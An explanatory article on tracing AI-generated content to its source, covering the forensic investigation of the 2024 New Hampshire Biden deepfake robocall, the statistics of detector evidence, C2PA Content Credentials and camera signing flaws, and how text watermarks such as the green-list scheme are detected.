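# Tracing AI-Generated Content to Its Source: Forensic Methods, Watermarks and Hardware Attestation

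## What it means to trace content to its source

Attribution of AI-generated content means establishing which model, provider or account produced a particular text, image, recording or video. It goes further than detection, which only establishes whether a machine made the content. It draws on statistics, cryptography and signal processing, and on ordinary investigative work with invoices and phone records. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025), for example, also applies it to tracing an output back to the data that a model learned from, which is mainly a copyright matter and a separate subject.

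### A fake recording and the two routes to its source

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went out to potential voters. A voice like President Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number from the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who had no part in the calls and was running a campaign urging voters to write in Biden's name.

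The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, investigated the calls, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how they were traced through steps that did not require analysing the audio. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company in the path. Lingo said it had received the calls from Life Corp, Life named a sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting's client was Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Subpoenaed emails showed that Kramer had sent an acquaintance a script at 8:57 on the morning of 20 January and received two versions of the recording at 10:13. Payment records showed that Kramer's father had sent the acquaintance $150.

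Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, describes how his voice-fraud company stripped silence and noise from a 39-second clip of the robocall, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces and scored each one for signs of synthesis. The company then compared the clip with 122 text-to-speech engines and found a "99% likelihood" that the source was ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, or a system using similar components. This is a vendor's account of its own proprietary tool, and it gives no error rates. Shortly afterwards, ElevenLabs suspended the account of the user who had made the recording, according to an unnamed person quoted by Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*.

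### Six questions, and who needs which answer

"Where did this come from?" covers at least six questions, and for the robocall, each had a different answer or an answer of different quality.

1. Did a machine make it? This is detection. Several tools agreed that the Biden voice was synthetic, including some that could not identify the technology behind it.
2. Which family of models? A family shares an architecture, training data or components, and so tends to leave similar traces. Pindrop's "or a system using similar components" is an answer at this level.
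3. Which exact model? Pindrop named a company's technology and stopped short of a version.
4. Which provider ran it? With a model that only its maker offers, the answer follows from the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, an investigator can be sure of the model and have no idea who ran it.
5. Which account? As a rule only the provider can answer, from its own records.
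6. Which person? The account is a lead here and no more. The FCC found that the acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, made the recording with ElevenLabs' software. The account would presumably have led to him, while the person whom the FCC fined $6 million was Kramer, who had written the script and ordered the calls.

Investigators do not have to answer these questions in order. The FCC found the person through the phone network and could have done so without knowing which software made the voice. Similarly, in Baltimore County, a fake recording of a school principal making racist remarks circulated in January 2024. Forensic experts found hallmarks of AI in the audio, The Washington Times (2025) reported, but that answered only the first question. The evidence that pointed to a particular man was that he had used the school's network to look up how to fake conversations with AI.

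Identifying the person responsible does not settle guilt either. Kramer admitted orchestrating the calls, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, as Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*. His defence made two arguments that tracing the calls could not resolve. It argued that the state's voter-suppression law did not cover a primary that the national party had not sanctioned, and that a message which never gave Biden's name, about a man who was not a declared candidate there, impersonated no candidate.

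How far content needs to be traced depends on who is asking. A social media platform deciding whether to label a post mostly needs to know whether it is AI-generated, but it needs to find out quickly and for millions of items. A provider wants to know whether its own system made the item and, if so, which account to suspend. A regulator enforcing companies' duties needs to identify the company. In the robocall case, the FCC also pursued Lingo, which settled for $1 million. A criminal court needs to identify the person. A developer whose model is accused of producing an item is in a harder position than any of these, since it may have to show that the model did *not* produce it. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes between users. Records of origin may help broad audiences, classifiers suit analysts, and high-stakes work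 such as election security or investigations of child abuse material probably calls for several methods at once.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, distinguishes three tasks: judging whether a text resembles machine output, working out how it was written, and vouching that a named individual wrote it in known circumstances. The distinction matters when an individual is accused, because people often treat a high score on the first task as an answer to the third. An exam board or employer that does this is accusing someone only because the text resembles machine output.

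### Traces, marks and records

The evidence for any of these answers comes in three kinds.

A generator trace is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its outputs as an unintended by-product of how it works, such as a tendency in word choice or a regularity in the sound spectrum. Pindrop's comparison relied on traces. Their main advantage is that they need no cooperation from the developer. But they aren't designed to be reliable, and they can change when the developer updates the model.

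The second kind of signal is a mark added deliberately. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generating system puts into the content itself, in the pixels, samples or word choices, for a matching detector to find later. An ownership mark is an unusual behaviour, or a pattern in the weights, that a developer plants in a model to recognise it if someone copies it. Deliberate marks can carry much stronger evidence than traces, but only the developer who planted a mark can build the detector for it. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) points out that without a shared registry, an investigator must try one developer's detector after another, and if all of them come back negative, may not have tried the right one.

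Content can also be traced through records that someone kept or signed. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, in a format set by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Providers may keep logs of what each account generated, or store the outputs and look up a suspect item among them. Hardware attestation is a statement, signed with a key held inside a chip, about which software ran on the chip and, where the design allows, what that software produced. A record can identify an account or a time of day, which no statistical pattern in a voice can do. But relying on a record means trusting the party that made it, and records are easily separated from the content because they are stored beside it or in a database.

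The word "fingerprint" has two meanings in this field, which causes confusion. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), uses it for what is better called a perceptual hash, a short descriptor of an image or recording that stays similar after small edits and so helps to find a stored copy. Many papers on generators use it for the unintended traces that generators leave in their output. Unlike a generator trace, which may appear in an output that nobody has seen before, a perceptual hash can match only content that somebody has already stored.

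### Hashes and digital signatures

Much of the evidence from records relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. A perceptual hash, by contrast, is designed to change little when the content changes little. A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key signed this exact hash, and the check fails if someone has altered the file since. A trusted organisation can also issue a certificate, which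 is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given company or device.

A valid signature establishes that the holder of a particular key vouched for a particular file and that the file has not changed since. It does not establish that the signed statement is true. Young and colleagues note that validated provenance does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer.

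The robocall shows how this goes wrong. American phone companies vouch for caller IDs under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that originates a call uses a digital signature to attest to how well it knows the caller's right to the number. Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024) reports that Lingo gave these calls the highest level of attestation, which made other companies less likely to spot them as fakes. Lingo had "rubber stamped" them, according to a statement published with the FCC's proposed fines. The company had not checked that its customer had any right to the number, and the false attestation did not require any failure in the cryptography.

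### What a positive result is worth

Most tests for traces and watermarks produce a score, and the tester picks a threshold above which the score counts as a match. The true positive rate is the share of content from the source that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other content that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also misses more content from the source, so a single figure such as "95% accurate" is of little use. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the true positive rate there. *AEyeDE* (2026), which describes one such detector, does so on the ground that false accusations are unacceptable in academic and forensic settings.

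The true and false positive rates alone don't give the probability that a flagged item came from the source. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that come from the source. Suppose a test flags 90% of a source's content and 1% of other content, and a platform runs it on 10,000 items, of which 1% come from the source. On average, the test would flag 90 items from the source and 99 others, so only about 48% of the flagged items would come from the source.

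| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| From elsewhere | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 flagged items, 90 (about 48%) come from the source, so more than half of the accusations are wrong, even though most people would call the test very good. Schnell works through a similar case with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. The detector's flags are right only about 16% of the time when 1% of the essays are machine-made, but 95% of the time when half of them are.

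The test in the table is nonetheless strong evidence, and the likelihood ratio expresses how strong. It is the probability of the finding if the item came from the source, divided by the probability of the same finding if it did not: 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The likelihood ratio works on odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives 90 to 99, which is the same 48%. If other evidence, such as a payment record, had already brought the odds to even, the same finding would raise them to 90 to 1, or about 99%. A likelihood ratio therefore describes only the test result, while a probability of origin always depends on an assumption about the starting odds, stated or not. Reaching 95% from a starting probability of 1 in 100 requires a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900. A test that flags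 90% of the source's content would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,100 to achieve that. The same arithmetic underlies Srinivasan's remark that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for spam filtering or education.

According to Schnell, an output like "98% AI-generated" might be a transformed model score, a percentile, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a probability calibrated on a quite different population. It is similarly unclear what Pindrop's 99% or the scores from ElevenLabs' own classifier measured. The ElevenLabs scores also depended heavily on the condition of the copy. When Bloomberg's reporters ran the classifier on the recording they had received from the state attorney general, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or from ElevenLabs. It reported an 84% match for the copy that Pindrop had cleaned.

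Likelihood ratios from independent findings multiply, so their logarithms, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence, add. Independence is hard to establish. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, shows that hits sharing the same model, shortcut or contamination are correlated, so the total evidence levels off as hits accumulate. The 84% figure came from the same clip as Pindrop's finding, after the same cleaning, so its independent weight is probably a good deal smaller than the number suggests.

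### Rates that do not travel, and lists that may be incomplete

A false positive rate depends on both the test and the population it is applied to. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that, with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on benchmark human text, the open version of the Pangram detector flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A little machine text among the controls may inflate those figures. The false positives also clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. If the false positive rate in the table above rises from 1% to 4.5% with nothing else changed, the share of flags that are correct drops from 48% to about 17%. At 28.5%, that share is about 3%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to roughly 3.

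Detector errors can also fall mostly on one group of people. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native writers of English as AI-generated. Those detectors are now outdated, but an investigator still has to check whether anyone has measured the error rate on material like the item being examined.

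Attribution has a difficulty that plain detection does not, because it picks a source from a list, the candidate set, and the true source may not be on it. The set is closed if the true source is known to be on the list and open otherwise. With a closed set, the only risk in choosing the best match is that it is the wrong member. With an open set, every candidate may be wrong, so the test also needs a way to return "none of these". Pindrop compared the robocall with 122 engines, a long list for the time, but the range of possible speech generators was open then and is even more so now that people can freely download and modify models. The phrase about similar components allows for a source outside the list.

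The more engines an examiner tests a clip against, the more likely a false match becomes. With separate tests for 122 engines, each with a 1% false positive rate, a clip would on average match 1.2 engines that had nothing to do with it. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 70%. A match found by searching every known generator is therefore weaker evidence than the same match with an engine that investigators already suspected on other grounds.

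### Why a missing mark means little and a valid one can mean a lot

Take a provider that watermarks everything it generates. Suppose, with invented but not absurd figures, that 30% of the copies in circulation still carry a readable mark, compression and re-recording having destroyed the rest, and that the detector finds a mark by accident in one unrelated item out of 10,000. Finding the mark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.0001 = 3,000. Not finding it has a ratio of about 0.70 / 1, so an investigator who began at even odds moves only to about 41%. The asymmetry comes from the fact that marks get lost all the time and rarely appear by chance. (How a detector can guarantee so low a rate of accidents is a matter for the arithmetic of watermarks.)

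The ElevenLabs classifier, which looked for the company's own output, shows how weak a negative result can be, although it may have relied on traces rather than a planted mark. A moderator on the company's support channel said the tool could recognise ElevenLabs audio only in the raw file, and only recordings of phone calls were available for immediate analysis. An investigator who treated the 2% result as clearance would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs. A negative result on the raw file would have been much stronger evidence, so the history of the copy matters as much as the quality of the test.

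Young and colleagues at Microsoft reserve the term "high confidence" for a C2PA record that validates against the file, or a watermark that leads back to such a record. They modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and perceptual hashes under attack, and only 20 reached high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. The rest gave weaker results or none. The team thinks perceptual-hash matches should go to forensic specialists and not appear on a public verification page.

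### The untraced source and the falsely blamed one

Attribution can fail in two ways. It can miss the real source because a mark is gone, a trace is too faint or nobody kept a log. It can also identify a source that had nothing to do with the content. A stricter threshold gives fewer false accusations but misses more real sources, and the right balance depends on how the finding will be used. A platform that only labels content can tolerate errors that would be indefensible in an expulsion hearing.

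Both failures happen by accident, but people also cause them deliberately, through removal and forgery. In January 2024, Srinivasan reasonably considered removal the more typical attack and the importance of forgery speculative, though he expected forgery to matter more once people wanted to know *which* model had made something, for instance to assign liability. Two years later, Young and colleagues devoted much of their report to "reversal attacks", which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Some involve no forgery in the technical sense. In one scenario, summarised in Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), an attacker makes a small edit to a genuine photograph with an AI fill tool and attaches credentials that accurately record the use of AI, leading viewers to doubt a real event. The spoofed caller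 ID in New Hampshire was a cruder version of this tactic that directed angry voters to an uninvolved household.

The likelihood ratio must also account for deliberate forgery. Testers measure false positive rates, including the one-in-10,000 figure above, on content that nobody has tampered with, so these rates put no limit on how often forged marks will appear. When forgery is possible, the denominator of the ratio has to include the chance that somebody forged the mark. If that chance is 1 in 100 in a given dispute, the ratio of 3,000 falls to about 30, however low the detector's false positive rate. The detector's published error rate is therefore little help to a developer blamed because of a forged mark. The developer would do better to search its own stored outputs for the item, if it kept them. NIST mentioned this approach in a 2024 footnote, adding that it had not yet been studied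 extensively.

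## Reading the signed record attached to a file

An examiner usually looks for a signed record first, because the check takes seconds and a good result can directly identify the provider or device. Careless handling can also easily destroy the record. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip Content Credentials from a file. An examiner who forwards a picture to a colleague through a messaging app may therefore lose the record before anyone has read it.

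### Preserving the file

The best copy to ask for is the earliest one that still exists, such as the file on the phone that took the picture, the attachment to the first email or the download from the generator's website. People usually hand over a later copy from a social media feed or group chat, which the platform has often recompressed. The New Hampshire robocall is an extreme case because a phone call transmits sound and not a file, so voters could not have received a signed record even if ElevenLabs had attached one to the original.

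When the file arrives, the examiner computes its cryptographic hash, writes it down and then works only on copies. Anyone who later doubts the evidence can recompute the hash to check whether the bytes have changed. Opening the file in an editor and saving it usually changes them. The examiner's log should also show who supplied the file, from which device or web address, through which apps and when. The significance of a missing signed record depends on that history.

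The examiner should also save the result of the check, since it can change while the file stays the same. Certificates expire, issuers revoke them, and the lists of trusted signers change. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, allows a validator (the software that checks a record) to store which version of the rules it applied and the address of the trust list it used. The examiner should save both with the date. Some files contain only a link to a record on a server. The specification has an error code for when the software cannot retrieve such a record, so it is safer to download it on the first day.

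### What the record contains

The technical name for a Content Credential is "manifest". An earlier edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains manifests using the example of a person taking a photograph with a camera that supports the format. The camera's software does the following:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are short statements about the file, such as details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and the action that created it. When an AI system performed the action, a field called digitalSourceType identifies it as such.
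2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file and stores it as one more assertion. This is the hard binding, which ties the record to one particular file.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single structure, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches the certificate that links the key to the signer.
5. Where possible, it has an independent time-stamping authority countersign the signature, which proves that the signature existed at that time.

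With H for the hash function and A₁ to Aₙ for the assertions, the core of the structure is:

A₁ = H(file)
claim = [H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₙ)]
signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Someone who alters a pixel changes H(file), so it no longer matches A₁. If they rewrite A₁ to fit, H(A₁) no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim too, the signature fails. They need the original signer's private key to repair the signature. If they sign with their own key instead, the record carries a different signer's certificate.

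H(file) covers less than the whole file. The record usually sits inside the file, and a hash cannot cover the place where it will itself be written, so the specification lets signers leave some ranges out. Since version 2.2, it has also let them leave out ordinary metadata sections. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the format, calls the resulting guarantee "weak file integrity" and argues that validators should detect a change to any bit. The C2PA specification partly addresses this objection by advising signers to cover the metadata where they can and having validators return an informational code when a signer has excluded more than the record itself.

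An investigator may want to rely on a photograph's GPS position, but the hash may not cover it. Even if it does, C2PA attributes the position to the signer only if it appears among the claim's "created" assertions. A second list, of "gathered" assertions, holds information from elsewhere in the workflow, including anything a person typed in. A caption in a properly signed record may therefore be supported only by the word of whoever wrote it.

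Editing software that supports the format adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient", so a file can carry a history of several signers. Nobody can fully recheck the earlier steps because, as C2PA explains in its plain-language guide, the new file does not usually contain the earlier version's data, which is needed to check the old hash. The later software checks each ingredient on import and records the result, and the examiner has to rely on that record. A later signer can also remove an assertion from an earlier manifest, for instance to protect someone who filmed police violence, but the new claim must list the removal, so the examiner can see that something was taken out.

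The most useful fields for attribution are the certificate, which names the signer, and the description of the software that made the claim, which sometimes includes its version. The core format does not identify the user, though extensions can. A record from an image generator can therefore establish the provider and perhaps the product, but tracing the account depends on the provider's logs.

### Who gets onto the trust list

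How far a reader can trust a certificate depends on who issued it. C2PA (2025) uses the system that secures websites, in which a certificate authority issues the signer's certificate and the validator keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. C2PA introduced its official trust list in January 2024 with version 2.0 of the specification, and later moved it into a conformance programme that decides which products qualify for certificates. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme, notes that participants in the first phase assert their own conformance, because audits were too complex for a quick launch. A place on the list is therefore weaker evidence than an independent audit would be.

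The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe began, maintains an open-source toolkit for the format. Its *Trust lists* reports that an older, interim list has been frozen since 1 January 2026, but validators can still consult it. Two validators can therefore disagree about the same file without either being faulty.

### What a validator reports

The toolkit described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests* returns one of three results: Invalid, Valid or Trusted. *ValidationState*, a reference page for the toolkit on docs.rs, defines Valid as a well-formed record whose cryptographic checks succeed. Trusted also requires a certificate that leads back to a trusted authority. "Valid" is easy to misread because it doesn't confirm who signed the file. Anyone can create a key and a certificate in any name, and a file signed with them can still be Valid, with a code showing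 that the signer is not on the trust list.

| The examiner's copy | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, signer on the trust list | Trusted | The named signer's key signed this file, apart from any excluded ranges |
| Intact, signer not on the list | Valid, with the code signingCredential.untrusted | The covered parts have not changed since signing, but the signer could be anyone |
| Edited in software that left the old record in place | Invalid, with a code such as assertion.dataHash.mismatch | The file and the record do not match |
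| Edited and signed again in supporting software | Trusted, if the new signer is on the list | The new signer vouches for the current version, and the earlier record appears as an ingredient |
| Stripped | No record to check | Very little without the history of the copy |

The mismatch in the third row can arise because someone retouched a signed photograph or because someone moved a genuine record onto an unrelated picture. If the record includes a thumbnail, comparing it with the picture often shows which happened.

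A file in the fourth row may have an unrecorded edit. Suppose someone crops a signed photograph in a program that ignores the C2PA format, then opens the photograph in one that supports it. The new record may omit the crop, but under C2PA the new signer implicitly attests to it. The final version then has a signer, but its recorded history is incomplete.

### Finding a record that has come off

C2PA addresses stripping with the soft binding, a second link that depends on the content and can survive a change in the bytes. It is either an invisible watermark, which carries a reference to the record, or a perceptual hash of the content. The signer also stores the record in a searchable repository, so software can read the watermark or compute the perceptual hash of a stripped copy and look for the matching record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark carries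 much less information than a signed record but can last long enough to lead back to it.

A record found this way does not validate against the copy, because the hard binding matches only the original bytes. The examiner has a genuine record of some file and a probable link from that file to the copy. The link is only as reliable as the watermark detector or perceptual hash used to find it, either of which can produce false positives, and the specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. Forgers can also attack the link. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites work on "soft-binding collisions", in which crafted content inherits the legitimate history of another file. If the repository or the signer can supply the original file, that helps a great deal, because the examiner can validate it and compare it with the copy.

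### Signing inside cameras and phones

A company that runs an image generator can keep its signing key on its own servers. A camera that signs each picture when it is taken must hold the key itself, and the camera's owner may be the one who wants to cheat. Security therefore depends on preventing the owner from extracting the key or getting the software to sign an image that did not come from the sensor. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures in October 2023, and phones have since begun doing so too.

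C2PA grades products by how well they resist such tampering. The conformance programme began with two levels, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to meet the higher one, which relies on hardware protection. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, C2PA may require evidence such as a statement signed by the phone's hardware. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that the certificate records the level, and that an individual device may have a lower level than its product's maximum. An examiner should therefore read the level from the certificate in the file rather than assume it from the phone model.

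A valid camera signature supports only the conclusion that a device of this type made this file by its normal process. It cannot establish what was in front of the lens. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the photo will carry a valid signature, and cryptographic checks will find nothing wrong. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* describes Camera Verify, Sony's subscription service for certain Alpha cameras, which checks whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject. The article gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the check would be as evidence in a dispute.

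### The Nikon suspension

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that added the Nikon Authenticity Service, a feature meant to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025). Nine days later the company suspended the service. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, had discovered that the multiple-exposure function could get around the authenticity check. The camera would sign a picture that included material it had not authenticated.

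Nikon's notice, reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), did not name the flaw. The company confirmed only that "an issue has been identified in the Nikon Authenticity Service" and promised an update after corrective measures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) described Horshack's finding as almost certainly the reason for the suspension.

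Horshack then obtained a valid signature on an exact digital copy of a generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, without photographing a screen. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that the suspension only prevented new users from installing certificates and left existing ones in place. Nikon later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

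The signer had signed something it should not have, like the phone company that attested to a false caller ID, but nobody had broken the cryptography. Revoking the certificate is a blunt remedy because it can invalidate honest photographs along with forgeries. Under C2PA's rules, a record without a time-stamp becomes invalid once the issuer revokes the certificate. A record with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation can still validate, because the certificate only has to have been good at the time of signing. A forgery from the same week as an honest photograph could therefore validate too, unless the issuer backdates the revocation to before both were signed.

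Certification at the higher level has not removed the problem. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published a generated picture that validates as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. In a contested case, an examiner should therefore look for evidence beyond a camera signature, such as the device itself, the frames taken just before and after, and an account from the person who took the picture.

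### Signed records that leave out the AI

A signer can mislead without forging anything. The format records AI involvement in an assertion, and if the signer omits it, the remaining assertions still hash correctly and the signature still validates. National cybersecurity agencies acknowledge in joint guidance, cited in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, that legitimate signers can sign misleading assertions.

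The omission need not be deliberate. An editor might import a generated image that has already lost its record, adjust the colours and export the result with a signed record of the adjustment. Every statement in that record would be true. An examiner can check the ingredient's status, since the specification has a code for an ingredient that arrived without a manifest. If that code is present, everything before the import is unrecorded. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also suggests comparing the signed history with any watermark in the pixels. If the record describes ordinary editing but the watermark belongs to an image generator, the discrepancy needs explaining.

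Young and colleagues describe the opposite case, a genuine photograph with a small, disclosed AI edit. The examiner has to check which action the AI performed, because a label with only the words "AI used" would make the photograph look synthetic.

### Support in 2026 and the missing record

Support for the format is now wide but uneven. C2PA counts more than 6,000 member and affiliate organisations with live applications, but this figure doesn't show what share of the files in circulation carry a record. The latest specification extends the format to live video. Adobe's editing programs attach records, as do some image generators. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google's messaging app began to show Content Credentials for photos, videos and audio, so far only on Android. Users have to press and hold the item and open its information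 page, which shows the file's history but gives no verdict on whether it is real. Google announced in September 2024 that the "About this image" panel in its search engine would show the credentials of pictures that have them. YouTube displays a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos, but Buchanan got that notice onto a video that no camera had captured.

Most copies that reach an investigator will still have no record. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without one is "Maybe", and it adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which such media count as less trustworthy. The World Privacy Forum warns that a missing record can still count against content. That would be unfair to an honest photographer with an older camera, and it would usually be wrong to treat the missing record as evidence against a file.

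How strongly a missing record suggests that a provider did not make an image depends on the route the copy took. Suppose, with invented figures, that the provider signs every image it generates and that 2% of copies on social media keep the record. For a copy from social media, a missing record has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, so it lowers a 50% probability that the provider made the image to 49.5%. Now suppose the file came straight from a suspect's download folder and that 95% of untouched downloads keep the record. The ratio is then about 0.05, and the probability falls from 50% to roughly 5%, provided that nobody had a reason to strip the record first.

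## Testing text for a watermark

Text usually reaches an investigator after someone has pasted it into an essay, an email or a post. Pasting leaves behind any signed record attached to the original file, but a watermark can remain because it consists of the model's choice of words.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token, given the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the software uses these to draw the next token at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could well continue with "grey" or "overcast" but hardly ever with "sugary". Entropy measures how much choice the model has at such a step. It is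 high when many tokens would fit and close to zero when only one would. A text watermark needs entropy because it works by influencing which token is drawn.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that later work still uses as a point of comparison. Before each draw, the software takes these steps:

1. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
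2. It uses that output to pick a share γ of the vocabulary, the green list. The remaining tokens form the red list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and recomputes the probabilities.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) generalizes this so that the list depends on the previous h tokens rather than just one.

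Adding δ multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ. If the model gave all the green tokens together a probability of P, their probability after the change is

P′ = e^δ·P / (e^δ·P + 1 − P)

With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, P is around 0.25 and P′ about 0.71 where many words would fit. Where the model gives a particular red token a probability of 99%, P is at most 0.01 and P′ at most about 0.07, so the red token still almost always appears. The green list changes with every token, so the scheme doesn't favour any single word throughout the text.

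The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. In text written without the key, each token has a chance γ of being green. With G green tokens among T, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in such text.

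Suppose a passage has 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and γ = 0.25. Unmarked text would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80 green tokens, then z = 4.9. Under the normal curve, the probability that unmarked text scores at least this high is near 5 in 10 million. If someone then rewrites part of the passage and 65 green tokens remain, z falls to 2.4 and the probability rises to about 0.7%. That score would still be suspicious in a single document chosen for other reasons, but it is a poor basis for an accusation if the document turned up in a large search.

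### False alarms over 10 million documents

The table applies the test to 10 million unmarked documents of 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.25. The last column uses the exact binomial distribution because the normal approximation understates the far tail.

| Green tokens needed for a flag | z | Expected false alarms, normal curve | Expected false alarms, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2.4 | about 72,000 | about 103,000 |
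| 75 | 4.1 | about 220 | about 610 |
| 80 | 4.9 | about 5 | about 22 |

A platform that scans everything its users post therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a lecturer with one suspect essay, so it will miss more watermarked text. An examiner who receives a p-value from a detector should find out whether it comes from the normal approximation. The two methods differ by a factor of more than four in the bottom row.

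These rates depend much less on who wrote the text than the error rates of ordinary AI detectors do. The key is chosen at random, independently of the writer's style, so a false positive happens only when the text matches the key by chance. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) points out that this randomness makes it possible to limit the false positive rate without any assumption about how humans write. Detectors that judge style have been biased against non-native writers of English, but that bias should not carry over directly to watermark tests.

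The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, and repetition breaks that assumption. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, "Obama" happens to be on the green list after "Barack". If a person writes a 200-token passage in which "Obama" follows "Barack" 20 times, the other 180 tokens contribute about 45 green ones, and the total of 65 gives z = 2.4 even though the text has no watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once, which removes the problem.

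### Short passages and predictable text

If the share of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length of the text. A passage of 50 tokens with 20 green ones has the same 40% share as the example above, but its z is only 2.4. At that share, a text needs about 134 tokens to reach z = 4.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their scheme on about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens, written by OPT-1.3B, a small open model of the time. With γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a threshold of z > 4, the detector caught 99.4% of them. With a weaker bias of δ = 1, it caught 72.9%. It flagged none of the human-written passages, but 500 are far too few to confirm the theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

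Most of the missed passages had low entropy. When the model reproduced a news story almost word for word, it could not favor green tokens, and one such output scored −1.13 although the watermark was on. The same happens with quotations, standard phrases, sums and code. More generally, *BiMark* (2025) notes that the p-value reflects only the false-positive rate, while the miss rate depends on entropy. A low z for a page of code is therefore very weak evidence that the model did not write it.

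### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can lower the quality of the text. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed changing only the source of the randomness. If the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.6. A watermarking system could instead compute the number from a secret key and the preceding words. "Overcast" would still appear 60% of the time across different contexts, but someone with the key could recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them more closely than chance would explain.

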